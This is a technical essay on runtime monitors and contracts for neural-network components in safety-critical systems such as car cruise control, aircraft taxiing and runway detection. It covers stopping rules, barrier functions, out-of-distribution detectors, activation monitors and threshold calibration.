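For a car that follows another, they derived the stopping rule above, including both special cases. Their version has an extra term for car length because they treat each car as a point.

They then trained a network in highway-env, a driving simulator, where it performed without fault. They ran it 1,000 times behind a car that made an emergency stop, with the network's own brakes limited to the guaranteed minimum. The network crashed 996 times, although every run started with enough room to stop. When they added a monitor that checked each action against the derived condition and overrode the ones that failed, it never crashed. The average score in the simulator rose from 5.4 to 16.5.

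The figure of 996 shows how badly a network can handle a situation that it rarely met in training. The simulated drivers in highway-env seldom brake sharply, and the network had learned that its own brakes always work at full power. The figure does not estimate how often such a network would crash on a road, because the car in front braked hard in every run. The zero is expected from the proof, as long as the simulator behaves like the model.

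The same condition can also be used to check a network before deployment. A verification program called NCubeV searched for every state in which the car could still stop but the network chose an action that failed the condition. After 3.6 hours it had found 14,917 regions of such states. The researchers simulated driving in ordinary traffic from examples of these states and got 538 crashes, all of which the car could have avoided by braking.

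A second network, trained with far more emergency stops, didn't crash in any of 1,000 test runs behind a braking car. But NCubeV found 11,059 regions where the network failed the condition, and simulations from those regions produced 4,852 crashes in ordinary traffic. The counts for the two networks aren't comparable, because the second search covered up to five cars instead of two. Still, a team relying on the 1,000 clean runs would have had no reason to suspect the second network. This is a good argument for keeping the check on after release, although the usual advice for hand-written code is to turn checks off.

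Most of the problems in the study came from differences between the model and the simulator. In the simulator's default configuration, the "brake" action only lowered a target speed. A car travelling at 10 metres per second with a target of 20 would "brake" to a target of 15 and speed up. The derived condition does not apply to such a car, so the researchers changed the configuration and trained their own network. In 181 of the second network's simulations in ordinary traffic, the car crashed even when it braked fully, which the proof had ruled out. These crashes came from the simulator's coarse time steps and disappeared with finer ones.

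Prebet and colleagues also tried a variant of the monitor that was meant to act only when the world matched the model. The simulator diverged from the model so often that this test would have disabled the monitor most of the time, so they kept only the most important parts of the test. They generally took the model to be right and the simulator wrong, and they admit that this won't always be justified.

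### Barrier functions

Control engineers have another way to obtain such conditions. A barrier function assigns a number B to every state of the machine, roughly its margin of safety. Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger (2024), in *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring*, give the three conditions it has to meet:

1. B is at least 0 in every starting state.
2. B is below 0 in every unsafe state.
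3. Wherever B is at least 0, dB/dt + B ≥ 0, where dB/dt is the rate at which B changes.

The third condition allows the margin to shrink, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero. If B starts at 4, then after t seconds it is at least 4e⁻ᵗ, which is never negative, so the machine never reaches an unsafe state. Engineers call such a function a control barrier function when they use it to decide which commands to allow.

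For the cruise controller, a natural choice for B is the spare distance if both cars brake now:

B = gap − v²/(2b) + w²/(2c)

With the numbers used above, B is 39.5 − 75 + 39.06 = 3.56 metres. If the car in front brakes as hard as it can, dB/dt is −v(1 + a/b), so the third condition becomes 30 × (1 + a/6) ≤ 3.56. The network would have to brake at 5.3 metres per second squared or more, whereas the stopping rule permits commands up to +1.1. The two rules differ in how fast they let the car use up its margin. Engineers usually multiply B by a constant that sets this speed. With a constant of 10 per second, the limit on the command rises to about +1.1, almost the same as under the stopping rule.

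This B isn't a complete certificate, which is the engineering term for a function that proves a property. If the car in front is much faster, B can be positive even when the gap is zero, which breaks the second condition. For complicated machines, it is hard to find a function that meets all three conditions everywhere, so researchers often train a second neural network as the barrier function, alongside the one that controls the machine. The training rewards both networks for meeting the conditions but doesn't guarantee that they will.

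Yu and colleagues built monitors for such pairs of networks. They assumed that the machine's equations are unknown, so the monitor estimates dB/dt by comparing B at two successive observations. They tested it on a simulated delivery drone flying among 1,024 others. Over 1,000 flights, the monitor flagged states where the drone was unsafe or a barrier condition failed, and the researchers retrained both networks on those states. The drone's share of time in safe states rose from 93.99% to 99.13%. Retraining only on states that were already unsafe raised it to 96.61%, so the barrier conditions provided useful information before the drone became unsafe.

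The results are less encouraging for using a learned barrier function as a check on a working machine. Before retraining, the third condition held only 45% of the time, though the drone was safe 94% of the time, so a check on that condition would have failed mostly while the drone was safe. Even after retraining, the condition failed about 9% of the time, and Yu and colleagues state that their method does not guarantee that the retrained networks are correct. By contrast, engineers can derive the stopping rule from known physics and examine each assumption.

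### Conditions that span several calls

A precondition or postcondition covers a single call, but some requirements concern what happens from one call to the next. For comfort, an engineer might want the acceleration to rise by no more than 2 metres per second squared between calls. Contract assertions have no stored state, so ordinary code has to keep the previous command and pass it in:

```cpp
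double command(const Reading r, const double previous)
    post (a : a - previous <= 2)
```

`previous` should be the command that reached the engine and brakes, which may differ from the network's last output if other code replaced it. The condition limits only increases, because the stopping rule depends on full braking being available at the next call. If the condition also limited decreases, the car would need four calls to get from +1 to −6.

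Other requirements involve longer periods. Suppose both cars are doing 30 metres per second and are 25 metres apart. The stopping rule requires only 21.75 metres for a command of 0, so every call passes. Yet the gap is less than the distance the car covers in one second. That is acceptable for a moment after another car has changed lanes, but not for the rest of the journey. Engineers write such requirements in temporal logic, a notation for statements about how things change over time:

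□ (gap < v × 1 s → ◇[0, 5 s] gap ≥ v × 1 s)

The square means "always" and the diamond means "at some point in the following interval". The formula means that whenever the gap is shorter than the distance the car travels in one second, it must be long enough again within five seconds.

A temporal-logic monitor is a runtime monitor that checks a formula like this against a stream of measurements. For this formula, at ten calls a second, it needs only a counter:

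```cpp
short_steps = (r.gap < r.own_speed * 1.0) ? short_steps + 1 : 0;
contract_assert (short_steps <= 50);
```

As with the count of bad radar readings, ordinary code updates the counter and the assertion only reads it. Fifty-one short readings in a row span five seconds and break the rule.

The monitor can't report a violation until the five seconds are over. If the gap is shrinking by 5 metres per second, it will be 25 metres shorter by then. A timed condition therefore suits slow problems such as tailgating, and the program must still check the stopping rule at every call.

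Some requirements have no time limit. For example, a car must eventually return to its set speed once the road is clear. A monitor can never report a violation of this requirement, because the car might still speed up later. Yu and colleagues point out the same problem for stability, the property that a machine settles towards its goal in the long run. In practice, the engineer has to choose a deadline so that a monitor can detect violations.

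He, Schumann and Yu (2022), in *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components*, used a temporal-logic monitor called R2U2 on a neural network that helps to steer a taxiing aircraft in a flight simulator. The network uses images from cameras on the wings to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading error. A simple controller then steers the aircraft using these estimates. One of the monitored conditions limits the estimated distance at every instant. Others allow brief errors, which the controller can correct, and raise an alarm only if a problem lasts. For instance, a heading error of more than 10 degrees should trigger an alarm unless it falls to 8 degrees or less within about ten seconds.

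Such formulas are easy to get wrong. The formula that He and colleagues print for the heading error requires the error to stay above 10 degrees until it is 8 or less. An error of 9 degrees immediately violates the formula as written, though they clearly meant to allow it.

Choosing the thresholds is also difficult. He and colleagues ran the simulated aircraft from many starting positions and counted how often it stayed within a given distance of the centre line. It stayed within 30 feet in almost no runs, and within 40 feet in about half. A loose enough limit would pass every run, but the aircraft might then leave the runway without an alarm. Simulations can show how often a given limit would raise an alarm, but engineers have to work out the safe limit from the width of the runway.

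## Can a precondition describe the inputs a network can handle?

A precondition can only roughly describe the inputs a network can handle. The range checks on `command` test whether a reading is physically plausible, but a network can fail on a plausible reading if its training included few like it. Prebet and colleagues' network failed in this way when the car in front braked hard. Engineers would like the precondition to require that the input resemble the training data, but nobody has an exact formula for that resemblance. Programs therefore check something easier to measure, and those checks often fail on inputs that the network handles well.

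The problem is most obvious with images. Suppose a carmaker replaces the radar with a camera and a second network, which estimates the gap from each picture:

```cpp
double estimate_gap(const Image& picture)
    pre (resembles_training_data(picture));
```

This condition is desirable because a network's test results carry over only to data distributed like its training and validation data, as *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems* (Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues, 2025) points out. An input unlike the training data is called out-of-distribution. But it isn't clear what `resembles_training_data` should calculate.

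Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, illustrate the difficulty by brightening a set of small photographs in steps. A network classified 93.7% of the originals correctly, then 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9% as the pictures got brighter. No step marks the point where the pictures stop resembling the training data. Even ordinary test images are almost never mathematical interpolations between training images, so only the training images themselves certainly belong with the training data.

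Guérin and colleagues give one unambiguous definition, under which a set of images is out-of-distribution if the network's accuracy on it falls below a chosen level. But this definition applies to a whole set, and a precondition has to be checked on a single image.

### The operating domain

Engineers can state a system's operating domain, which is the set of conditions in which they intend it to work, such as daylight and a dry road. A program can check many of these conditions without analyzing the input image, using a clock or a rain sensor. A failed check means that somebody is using the system in conditions its makers did not intend.

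The operating domain is different from the region where the network is reliable. On a dry, sunny day, which is inside the declared domain, the gap estimate may be wrong because the sun is low or the car in front is towing a boat. At dusk, which is outside the domain, the estimate may still be accurate. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, therefore distinguish the declared domain from the inputs distributed like the training data and from the inputs on which a particular network is correct. Safety depends on this last region, which can change with each retraining. No program can directly test whether an input belongs to it, because that would require knowing the right answer.

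Even a perfect check for resemblance to the training data would miss some of a network's errors. Guérin and colleagues simulated such a check by using the known labels of their test images, in 54 combinations of network and unusual data. When the unusual images showed kinds of object the network had never been trained on, the check still missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most cases, because the network also made mistakes on ordinary images. When the images were altered, for example by blurring or brightening, the check missed more errors and rejected many images that the network had classified correctly.

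### Range checks on features

The simplest substitute for `resembles_training_data` is a set of range checks. Dario and colleagues tested two kinds of range check on a network that finds the runway in pictures taken from a landing aircraft.

The first checks the operating domain, using the aircraft's position and attitude from other sensors to test whether six numbers are within set ranges. For example, the aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway and roll no more than 10 degrees either way. The declared domain also requires clear daylight, but the monitor could not check this because the dataset has no weather records. Only 64% of the 12,212 images supplied for training were inside these ranges, and the researchers discarded the rest.

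The second check measures four properties of the picture: brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixels are) and the amount of edge detail. For each property, the researchers fitted a curve to the training values and marked off the extremes at both ends, such as the outermost 1%. A picture fails if any of its four values falls in these extremes.

They tried both checks on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 new runways. The network was wrong on 20.2% of the images, by a strict standard for locating the runway. The domain check rejected 20.5% of the images. I calculate from the published shares that the network was wrong on 22% of the rejected images and 20% of the accepted ones, so leaving the declared domain made little difference to its reliability. The picture check did no better, with error rates of 21% and 20%, and neither check worked much better than rejecting images at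 random.

The picture check was more useful when the researchers damaged the images. With the heaviest noise, the network was wrong on 82% of images and the check rejected all of them. With the heaviest fog, the check caught 96% of the errors but also rejected 94% of the images the network handled correctly. With a medium "frosted" blur, it caught only about a sixth of the errors.

Checking each value against its own range also misses unusual combinations. A gap of 5 metres and a speed of 40 metres per second may both occur in the training data, but never together. Some detectors therefore use the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input is from the average of the training data, taking into account how the values usually vary together.

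### Activation monitors

Another approach is to look inside the network. Each layer of a network turns one list of numbers into another, and the numbers a layer produces are its activations. An activation monitor records these during training and flags new patterns later. Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, designed an influential one for networks that sort images into classes. They build it in three steps:

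1. Run the training images through the network and record the activations of a layer near the output, keeping only images that the network classifies correctly.
2. Within each class, group similar recordings into clusters.
3. For each cluster, store the lowest and highest value of every neuron. These limits form a box.

When the program runs, the network picks a class, and the monitor accepts it if the activations lie inside one of the boxes for that class.

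In their small example, the layer has two neurons. For one class, five training inputs gave the activations (0.02, 0.33), (0.04, 0.30), (0, 0.27), (0, 0.30) and (0, 0.39). The box therefore runs from 0 to 0.04 for the first neuron and from 0.27 to 0.39 for the second. When the network assigns a new input to this class, the monitor accepts it if its activations are (0.03, 0.35) but rejects it if they are (0.10, 0.35), because 0.10 is outside the first neuron's range. These comparisons take little computation, and monitoring 10,000 images of handwritten digits took about two seconds on a laptop.

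The monitor never rejects an image used to build it. Henzinger and colleagues also show that every rejection is justified once the boxes have "converged", meaning that no further input from a known class could enlarge them. Until then, the monitor can raise false alarms because the boxes are too small, and nobody can confirm convergence from a finite set of images.

The researchers tested the monitor on four image collections, training each network on some of the classes and then showing it all of them. Enlarging the boxes reduces false alarms but makes the monitor miss more unfamiliar inputs. With five known and five unknown digits, enlarging the boxes by 9% eliminated false alarms. The German traffic sign collection had fewer than 1,000 training images per class, too few for the boxes to stabilize, so the researchers enlarged them by 10% from the start.

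Guérin and colleagues later tested a simplified version in their 54 combinations. On average, it caught 75% of the network's errors, and 68% of its alarms corresponded to actual errors. Leaving misclassified images out of the training data, as Henzinger and colleagues had done, raised the share of errors caught to 77%.

Dario and colleagues' box monitor was the best of their three checks on undamaged runway images. It rejected 10.6% of them, and the network was wrong on 38% of those. But on images with the heaviest noise, it caught only 6% of the network's errors. On the undamaged images, the three checks together caught 48% of the errors and rejected 39% of the images the network handled correctly. The researchers concluded that monitors with so many false alarms are not ready for safety-critical systems.

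An unfamiliar input can also produce familiar activations. For example, a lorry painted on a billboard may produce much the same activations as a real lorry. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that detectors of this kind will unavoidably make some errors, because they test whether the network's internal features are unusual rather than whether the input is. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes a narrower test of whether the features that the network relies on for its answer are present.

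A box is an exact precondition for one use. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023) describes how engineers can try to prove that the layers after the monitored one never produce an unsafe output from activations inside the box. This is a much smaller problem than verifying the whole network because the proof doesn't have to deal with pixels. If the proof succeeds, it holds whenever the box check passes. However, it doesn't cover the earlier layers, which may turn a picture of a near car into the activations for a distant one.

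### Preconditions from the weights

For ordinary code, programmers can calculate a precondition by working backwards from a postcondition. If x must be at least 10 after the program adds 3 to it, x must be at least 7 beforehand. This is the weakest precondition, the least demanding one that guarantees the result. Ahmed, Gao and Rajan (2024) applied the idea to trained networks with a tool called DeepInfer, described in *Inferring Data Preconditions from Deep Learning Models for Trustworthy Prediction in Deployment*.

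Suppose the last layer takes one number x, calculates z = 2x + 1 and outputs 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and the postcondition is an output of at least 0.95. Then z must be at least ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.94, so x must be at least about 0.97. That condition becomes the postcondition of the layer before, and the same step is repeated for each earlier layer until it gives a condition on the network's input.

Real layers have many inputs, and an exact condition on them rarely splits into a separate limit for each. If two inputs must add up to at least 2, then 3 and 0 are acceptable, but a rule that each must be at least 1 would reject them. DeepInfer uses a least-squares approximation to get separate limits anyway. The published rule for this kind of layer also subtracts the 1 after dividing by 2 instead of before. In the example, it gives x ≥ 0.47, which allows outputs as low as 0.87.

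The resulting limits therefore don't guarantee the postcondition, so DeepInfer uses them as statistical evidence. It counts how often validation data violate the limit for each input feature, and averages the counts to get a threshold. For new data, it compares each feature's count with this threshold. It labels the prediction "incorrect" if more features are above the threshold than below it, "correct" if fewer are, and "uncertain" if the numbers are equal.

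Ahmed and colleagues tested DeepInfer on 29 networks and four tables of data, on subjects such as diabetes and bank customers. They report a recall of 0.98 for the more accurate networks. But recall here is the share of the network's correct predictions that DeepInfer accepts, and a tool that accepted everything would score 1. One diabetes network made 119 correct predictions and 34 wrong ones. DeepInfer accepted 118 of the correct ones and 33 of the wrong ones, so as a safety check it caught one error in 34. (Another table in the paper shows it accepting far fewer of the same network's predictions, 108 in all.)

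*Design by contract for deep learning APIs and models* (Ahmed, 2024) presents DeepInfer alongside a more conventional use of contracts, which adds checks to the library calls that programmers use to build and train networks. These checks found 259 performance bugs in a collection of 272 faulty programs. They apply to code that people wrote, where somebody knows what a correct call looks like.

### Detectors in 2025 and 2026

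Newer detectors can score well in the laboratory. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares 15 of them on controllers trained by trial and error in six environments. The best had an average AUROC of 0.958, where AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen abnormal case higher than a randomly chosen normal one. The researchers warn that a less careful test would have made the benefit of their main idea look about ten times as large.

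A detector with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) points out that a working detector has to use a single threshold, and any normal case that scores above that threshold sets off a false alarm. If the scores of normal and abnormal cases followed bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.958 that caught 90% of abnormal cases would also flag about 12% of normal ones.

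Image benchmarks often set the threshold so that the detector judges 95% of one group correctly, either the familiar or the unfamiliar images, and then report its error rate on the other group. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) uses images from the validation set of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. The lowest error rate of any combination of network and detector was 64.4%. The network that did best on other datasets averaged 21.2% on those datasets and 65.0% on this one. Cleaning 11 datasets reduced the average error rate from 22.6% to 12.2%, so some of the errors on older benchmarks come from faulty test data.

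*ICONIC-444* (2026) reports a similar result on a dataset of 3.1 million images for sorting food and other materials. In a task with almonds, when the detector with the best average was set to accept 95% of the familiar images, it also accepted 93.4% of the images of rye flakes.

### Why most alarms are false

Even a much better detector would raise mostly false alarms if errors were rare. Suppose the gap network processes 100,000 frames and makes 100 serious errors. A monitor that catches 90% of the errors and raises a false alarm on 1% of the good frames would raise 90 correct alarms and 999 false ones.

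| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network wrong | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Network right | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 1,089 alarms, about 8%, are real. At ten frames a second, the 100,000 frames last 2 hours and 47 minutes, with a false alarm about every ten seconds. For half of the alarms to be real, the monitor could raise false alarms on no more than 0.09% of good frames.

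Benchmarks seldom show this problem, because networks make many errors on the test sets. Guérin and colleagues found that 68% of alarms were real, but a large share of the images had been chosen to be difficult. On an ordinary road, far fewer of the same monitor's alarms would be real, as a percentage.

Frames a tenth of a second apart are almost identical, so a picture that causes one false alarm will probably cause several. Waiting for several alarms in a row therefore probably helps less than it would if false alarms were independent, in which case two in succession would occur on only 0.01% of good frames. Waiting also delays the response, and a car travelling at 30 metres per second covers 15 metres in five frames.

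The alarm is still informative. In the example, the chance that a frame is wrong is 1 in 1,000 before the check, about 1 in 12 after an alarm, and about 1 in 10,000 if there is no alarm. The check estimates a risk, so a failed check doesn't show that anything is broken, but the car may reasonably respond by keeping a longer gap.

This condition differs from Meyer's preconditions because failing it doesn't indicate a bug in the calling code. If `estimate_gap` receives an unfamiliar picture, perhaps because of the weather, the calling code has only passed on what the camera recorded. By Khlebnikov and Lakos's test, the condition belongs with input validation. Engineers should therefore check it in ordinary code that returns a score, and decide separately what the car does at each level of risk.

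The check may be more useful when applied to many frames than to one. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) recommends looking for both shifts in the data as a whole and single odd inputs, and using the results to decide when to retrain the network and revise the safety case. If the share of frames with alarms rises from 1% to 3% over a month, something has probably changed, even if most of the alarms are false.

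### Calibrating the threshold

Defenders of such monitors can reply that engineers can set the threshold from data instead of guessing it. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that does this and guarantees a maximum rate of false alarms.

Suppose engineers collect 999 frames that the network handled correctly and calculate a score for each, with higher scores for stranger frames. They set the threshold at the 990th-lowest score. If a new frame that the network also handles correctly is drawn in the same way as the others, it is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000. Its score exceeds the threshold only if it ranks in the top ten, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 10 in 1,000, or 1%. In general, for n calibration frames and a permitted false-alarm rate α, the threshold is the score with rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

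The guarantee holds for any network and any score. By contrast, a common rule flags values more than three standard deviations from the mean because 99.7% of values in a normal distribution lie closer. Cheng and colleagues warn against assuming a normal distribution, and without that assumption, Chebyshev's inequality guarantees this for only 88.9% of values.

However, the guarantee limits only the average rate of false alarms, which could be 0.5% by day and 5% at night. It doesn't ensure that the monitor will catch any errors, and even random scores would meet it. The false-alarm rate in the example was already 1%, so calibrating to 1% would leave the driver with just as many false alarms. To guarantee no more than one an hour on average, engineers would need at least 35,999 calibration frames. Those frames would have to come from separate situations, because consecutive frames from one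 drive are nearly identical.

The guarantee no longer holds when new frames come from a different distribution than the calibration frames, for instance after a change of camera or the first snow. Engineers want the monitor for these situations. An alarm is still good evidence that something has changed, because alarms were rare on the calibration data. But if the monitor raises no alarm, the calibration gives no assurance that the network is right.

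Engineers could also calibrate the monitor to catch 90% of known errors. This works for future errors of the same kinds, but *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (Dang, Delmas and colleagues, 2024) points out that if engineers had examples of the problems a network would meet, they would normally include them in its training. The calibration target also matters. In 116 of 864 experiments with thresholds tuned for the F1 score, a popular measure of accuracy, the monitor rejected every test image.

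Conformal prediction may be more useful when engineers apply it to the gap estimate itself. Suppose they compare 999 estimates with accurate measurements, and the 990th smallest overestimate is 2 metres. The program can then subtract 2 metres from every estimate before it calls `room_to_stop`. In the earlier example, with the car at 30 metres per second and the one in front at 25, an estimated gap of 39.5 metres becomes 37.5. The stopping rule then rejects a command of 0 and requires the car to brake at about 2.9 metres per second squared. On roads like those used for calibration, the true gap will be at least as long as the reduced estimate in 99% of frames, but at ten frames a second it will be shorter in one frame every ten seconds on average.

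## Why can a network's correct behaviour rarely be written as a postcondition?

Engineers usually train a network because nobody can write down the rule for the task. Without the rule, they can't write a postcondition that tests whether an answer is right. The stopping rule can judge a braking command because it follows from physics, but it takes the gap as given. If a network estimates the gap from a camera picture, the obvious postcondition would be:

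```cpp
double estimate_gap(const Image& picture)
    post (g : std::abs(g - true_gap(picture)) <= 1);
```

Somebody would have to write `true_gap`. Anyone who could write it would call it directly and have no need for the network.

### Tasks without a rule

A program receives a picture as a list of numbers that give the colour of each pixel. No known formula over these numbers is true exactly when the picture shows a pedestrian, who may be far away, half hidden by a parked van or carrying an umbrella. In *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Seshia, Desai and colleagues argued that when a network imitates human perception, a formal specification of its task is "very hard, if not impossible" to write.

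The textbook *Machine Learning in Production* (Kästner, 2025) compares two functions. One takes a date and returns the next day in the Gregorian calendar. That description determines the right answer for every valid date, so a single wrong answer is a bug, even if nobody thinks it worth fixing. The other function decides whether a radiology image shows signs of cancer. Its description states the goal but doesn't specify the right answer for each image. Doctors' labels provide the right answers only for the images they have labelled.

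Kästner concludes that a trained model can't be correct or incorrect in the usual sense, because there is no specification to compare it with, and recommends avoiding the term "model bug". A developer should instead ask whether the model is good enough for its purpose, given that it will sometimes be wrong. DeepMind (2019), however, described three ways to find and eliminate "bugs in learned predictive models", including formal verification, which requires somebody to state a property first. It is reasonable to call it a bug when a network breaks a stated property, but nobody has managed to state "recognises pedestrians" as such a property.

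The code that trains a model can have bugs. *BuggyMLE* (2026) is a benchmark of bugs planted in such code, including one that shuffles the training inputs but not their labels. Some of the bugs lower the model's test score without changing its validation score, which developers watch while they work. Although a particular line of code is at fault, no one would find it from any single output of the finished model.

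The difficulty comes from the task, not from the use of a network. Researchers have trained networks to sort lists, and Seshia and colleagues point out that a complete specification exists for sorting programs. The output must be in order and contain the same items as the input, and ordinary code can check both. For some tasks, checking an answer is far easier than finding it. For example, a program can check the prime factors of a large number by multiplying them together. But checking whether "pedestrian" is the right label for a picture seems to be about as hard as producing the label.

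### No reference answer at run time

Before release, engineers can compare a network's answers with labels that people have supplied. After release there are no labels, so the natural substitute is to compare its answers with another system's. This works well for compilers. A tool called CSmith generated random C programs, compiled each one with several compilers and compared how the results behaved, which exposed hundreds of compiler bugs. When two compilers disagreed, their developers could consult the definition of C to see which was wrong.

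When two networks disagree, there is no such definition to settle the disagreement. Agreement between them is also weak evidence, because models trained on the same data often make similar mistakes, as Kästner notes. A comparison is most useful when the team has an accurate reference that is too slow or expensive for normal use. For example, a carmaker could run a very large model on recorded images after each drive, even if that model is too slow to control the brakes during the drive.

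A different kind of sensor would be more independent. If the car still had its radar, an assertion could require the camera's estimate to be within a few metres of the radar's. A failure would show that at least one estimate was wrong, but not which one.

The lack of a reference answer also explains why so many monitors examine inputs and activations instead of answers. *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (Wu, Falcone and Bensalem, 2021) describes this as a move from checking behaviour to checking data. It extends the box monitor of Henzinger and colleagues by also storing boxes for inputs that the network classified wrongly. The monitor accepts an input if its activations lie only in boxes from correct answers, reports "uncertain" if they also lie in a box from wrong answers, and otherwise rejects the input. This uses more of the available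 evidence, but the monitor still assesses only how closely an input resembles those the network previously classified correctly or wrongly.

### Requirements that hold only at a rate

Suppose a carmaker buys a pedestrian detector, and the supplier promises that it will be right in 99.9% of frames. Anyone with enough labelled frames can test this promise, but no single call can violate it. A missed pedestrian may be one of the errors the contract allows.

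A date function that gave the right next day for only 99.9% of dates would be unacceptable. The detector's percentage is its success rate over a collection of inputs, so it depends on how those inputs were chosen. Most trained models give the same answer every time they receive the same input, so calling the detector again won't help.

Kästner's example is a cancer screening programme in which 1 patient in 2,000 has cancer. A model that always answers "no cancer" is right for 99.95% of patients and finds none of the cases. Similarly, a detector that never reports a pedestrian would meet the 99.9% requirement on any road where fewer than 1 frame in 1,000 contains a pedestrian.

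The contract therefore needs separate error rates for frames with and without pedestrians, and probably for children, wheelchair users and people at night. Kästner calls such subsets slices. To be 95% confident that the error rate in a slice is below 0.1%, a team needs at least 2,995 independent frames from that slice with no errors. If the true rate were 0.1%, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent frames would be 0.999ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at n = 2,995. Few teams will have that many independent frames of wheelchair users at night.

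Components with the same success rate can also behave differently. Google Research's *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (2021) reports that models can pass the usual test on held-out data and still behave inconsistently in use, even between training runs. This undermines Meyer's rule for replacing components, which would allow a retrained detector with the same 99.9% rate to replace the old one because its guarantee is no weaker. But the new detector may fail on different frames. If the old one mostly missed distant pedestrians and the new one misses some nearby ones, the car is less safe even though the contract hasn't changed.

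A C++26 postcondition cannot express a rate. Ordinary code could count errors for an assertion to test, but that would require a way to identify which answers were wrong.

Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that contracts for learned components should allow probabilities, sets of possible values and conditions that vary with the situation. Under their proposal, a pedestrian detector would report the label "pedestrian" along with the evidence for its answer, the place and time to which it applies, an estimate of its uncertainty, and the conditions in which it should be reliable. The detector could also answer "unknown".

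A program can check some of this on each call, such as whether the stated uncertainty is below a limit. But checking whether that uncertainty is accurate again takes many calls, because one wrong answer at 90% confidence doesn't show that the detector's figure was too high. Zheng and colleagues accept that such contracts record what engineers expect of a component and don't by themselves guarantee anything.

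### Properties that compare several inputs

Some requirements are exact and need no reference answer, but involve more than one call. In the cruise controller, if the speeds stay the same, a longer gap should never lead to a lower command. This property is called monotonicity:

for all x₁ and x₂, if x₁ ≤ x₂ then f(x₁) ≤ f(x₂)

Suppose the network commands +0.4 at a gap of 40 metres and +0.1 at 41 metres. Either command could be acceptable alone, but together they break the rule. Computer scientists call a requirement like this a hyperproperty, meaning that nobody can judge it from a single run of the program. Seshia and colleagues found that many of the properties researchers want from networks are hyperproperties:

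| Property | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Similar inputs get similar answers | Faint noise in a picture does not hide a pedestrian |
| Semantic invariance | Inputs with the same meaning get the same answer | A car is still a car when it is further to the left |
| Monotonicity | Raising an input never lowers the output | A higher income never turns a loan approval into a refusal |
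| Individual fairness | Similar people get similar answers | Two applicants with nearly the same finances get the same decision |
| Demographic parity | The chance of an answer does not depend on a sensitive attribute | Men and women get loans at the same rate |

Demographic parity combines two of the obstacles, because it compares rates across whole groups of people.

A programmer can force a comparison of two inputs into a postcondition by calling the network again:

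```cpp
double command(const Reading r)
    post (a : network(std::min(r.gap + 1, 200.0) / 200,
                      r.own_speed, r.lead_speed) >= a);
```

This condition tests whether the network would have commanded at least as much with one more metre of gap. It roughly doubles the computation and checks only one of the countless pairs the property covers. If it fails, the programmer knows the two commands are inconsistent but not which is wrong. The +0.4 may have been too high, or the +0.1 too low.

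Another problem with robustness is that somebody has to define "similar". The usual definition sets a limit β on the pixel distance between two pictures, and the network must give the same answer for a picture x and every picture within β of it. But pixel distance is a poor guide to meaning. Slightly darkening a whole picture changes every pixel and leaves the pedestrian in place, while erasing a distant pedestrian changes only a few pixels.

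No useful yes-or-no detector can satisfy this definition for all pictures. A picture of a street with a pedestrian can be turned into a picture of the same street without one in steps smaller than β. Under the definition, the answer must stay the same at every step, so both pictures must get the same answer. The same is true of any two pictures, so only a detector that always gives the same answer satisfies the definition. Engineers therefore have to limit the requirement to the neighbourhood of chosen pictures, or accept that it will fail for some.

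Seshia and colleagues suggested measuring similarity between scenes instead of pixels. A scene describes the cars, people and road, and a renderer can turn it into a picture. Comparing scenes matches meaning better, but somebody has to decide which scenes count as similar, and in 2018 they called the results so far very preliminary.

### Nobody to blame

Meyer's scheme blames every violation on either the caller or the component. Kästner, Kang and Apel, in *Feature Interactions on Steroids*, a 2021 article, explain why this breaks down when a system combines several models. Their example is a program that writes captions for photographs in three steps:

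1. A detector decides which of 1,000 common objects are in the picture.
2. A language model writes 500 plausible sentences about those objects.
3. A ranking model compares the sentences with the picture and picks the best.

Given a photograph of a "cake" made of nappies for a baby shower, the program produced the caption "A blender sitting on top of a cake". The detector had reported a blender that wasn't there. The language model had written a sentence about the blender sitting on a cake, and the ranking model had chosen that sentence despite the detector's low confidence. Each model could have prevented the mistake, but none had a specification requiring it to. Kästner and colleagues point out that a self-driving system from Baidu contains 18 models.

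Blame is just as hard to assign when the contract promises an accuracy rate. Suppose the pedestrian detector misses someone for half a second and the car brakes late. The supplier can show that the detector was right in 99.95% of frames that month, which is better than promised, and the carmaker can show that its code passed on a clear picture, so neither has broken the contract.

Suppose instead that the rate drops to 99.5% in January. The supplier says the promise never covered snow, and the carmaker says snow is normal. To settle the argument, they would need an exact description of the inputs the detector can handle, which neither has.

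Engineers already have this problem. For *An Investigation of Challenges Encountered When Specifying Training Data and Runtime Monitors* (2023), Heyn, Knauss and colleagues interviewed a developer and test engineer who had worked on automated driving for 25 years. When the system misbehaved, this engineer's team couldn't tell whether the classification, the planning or the execution was at fault, partly because the model's supplier did not want to reveal all the details.

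### Contracts that do find bugs

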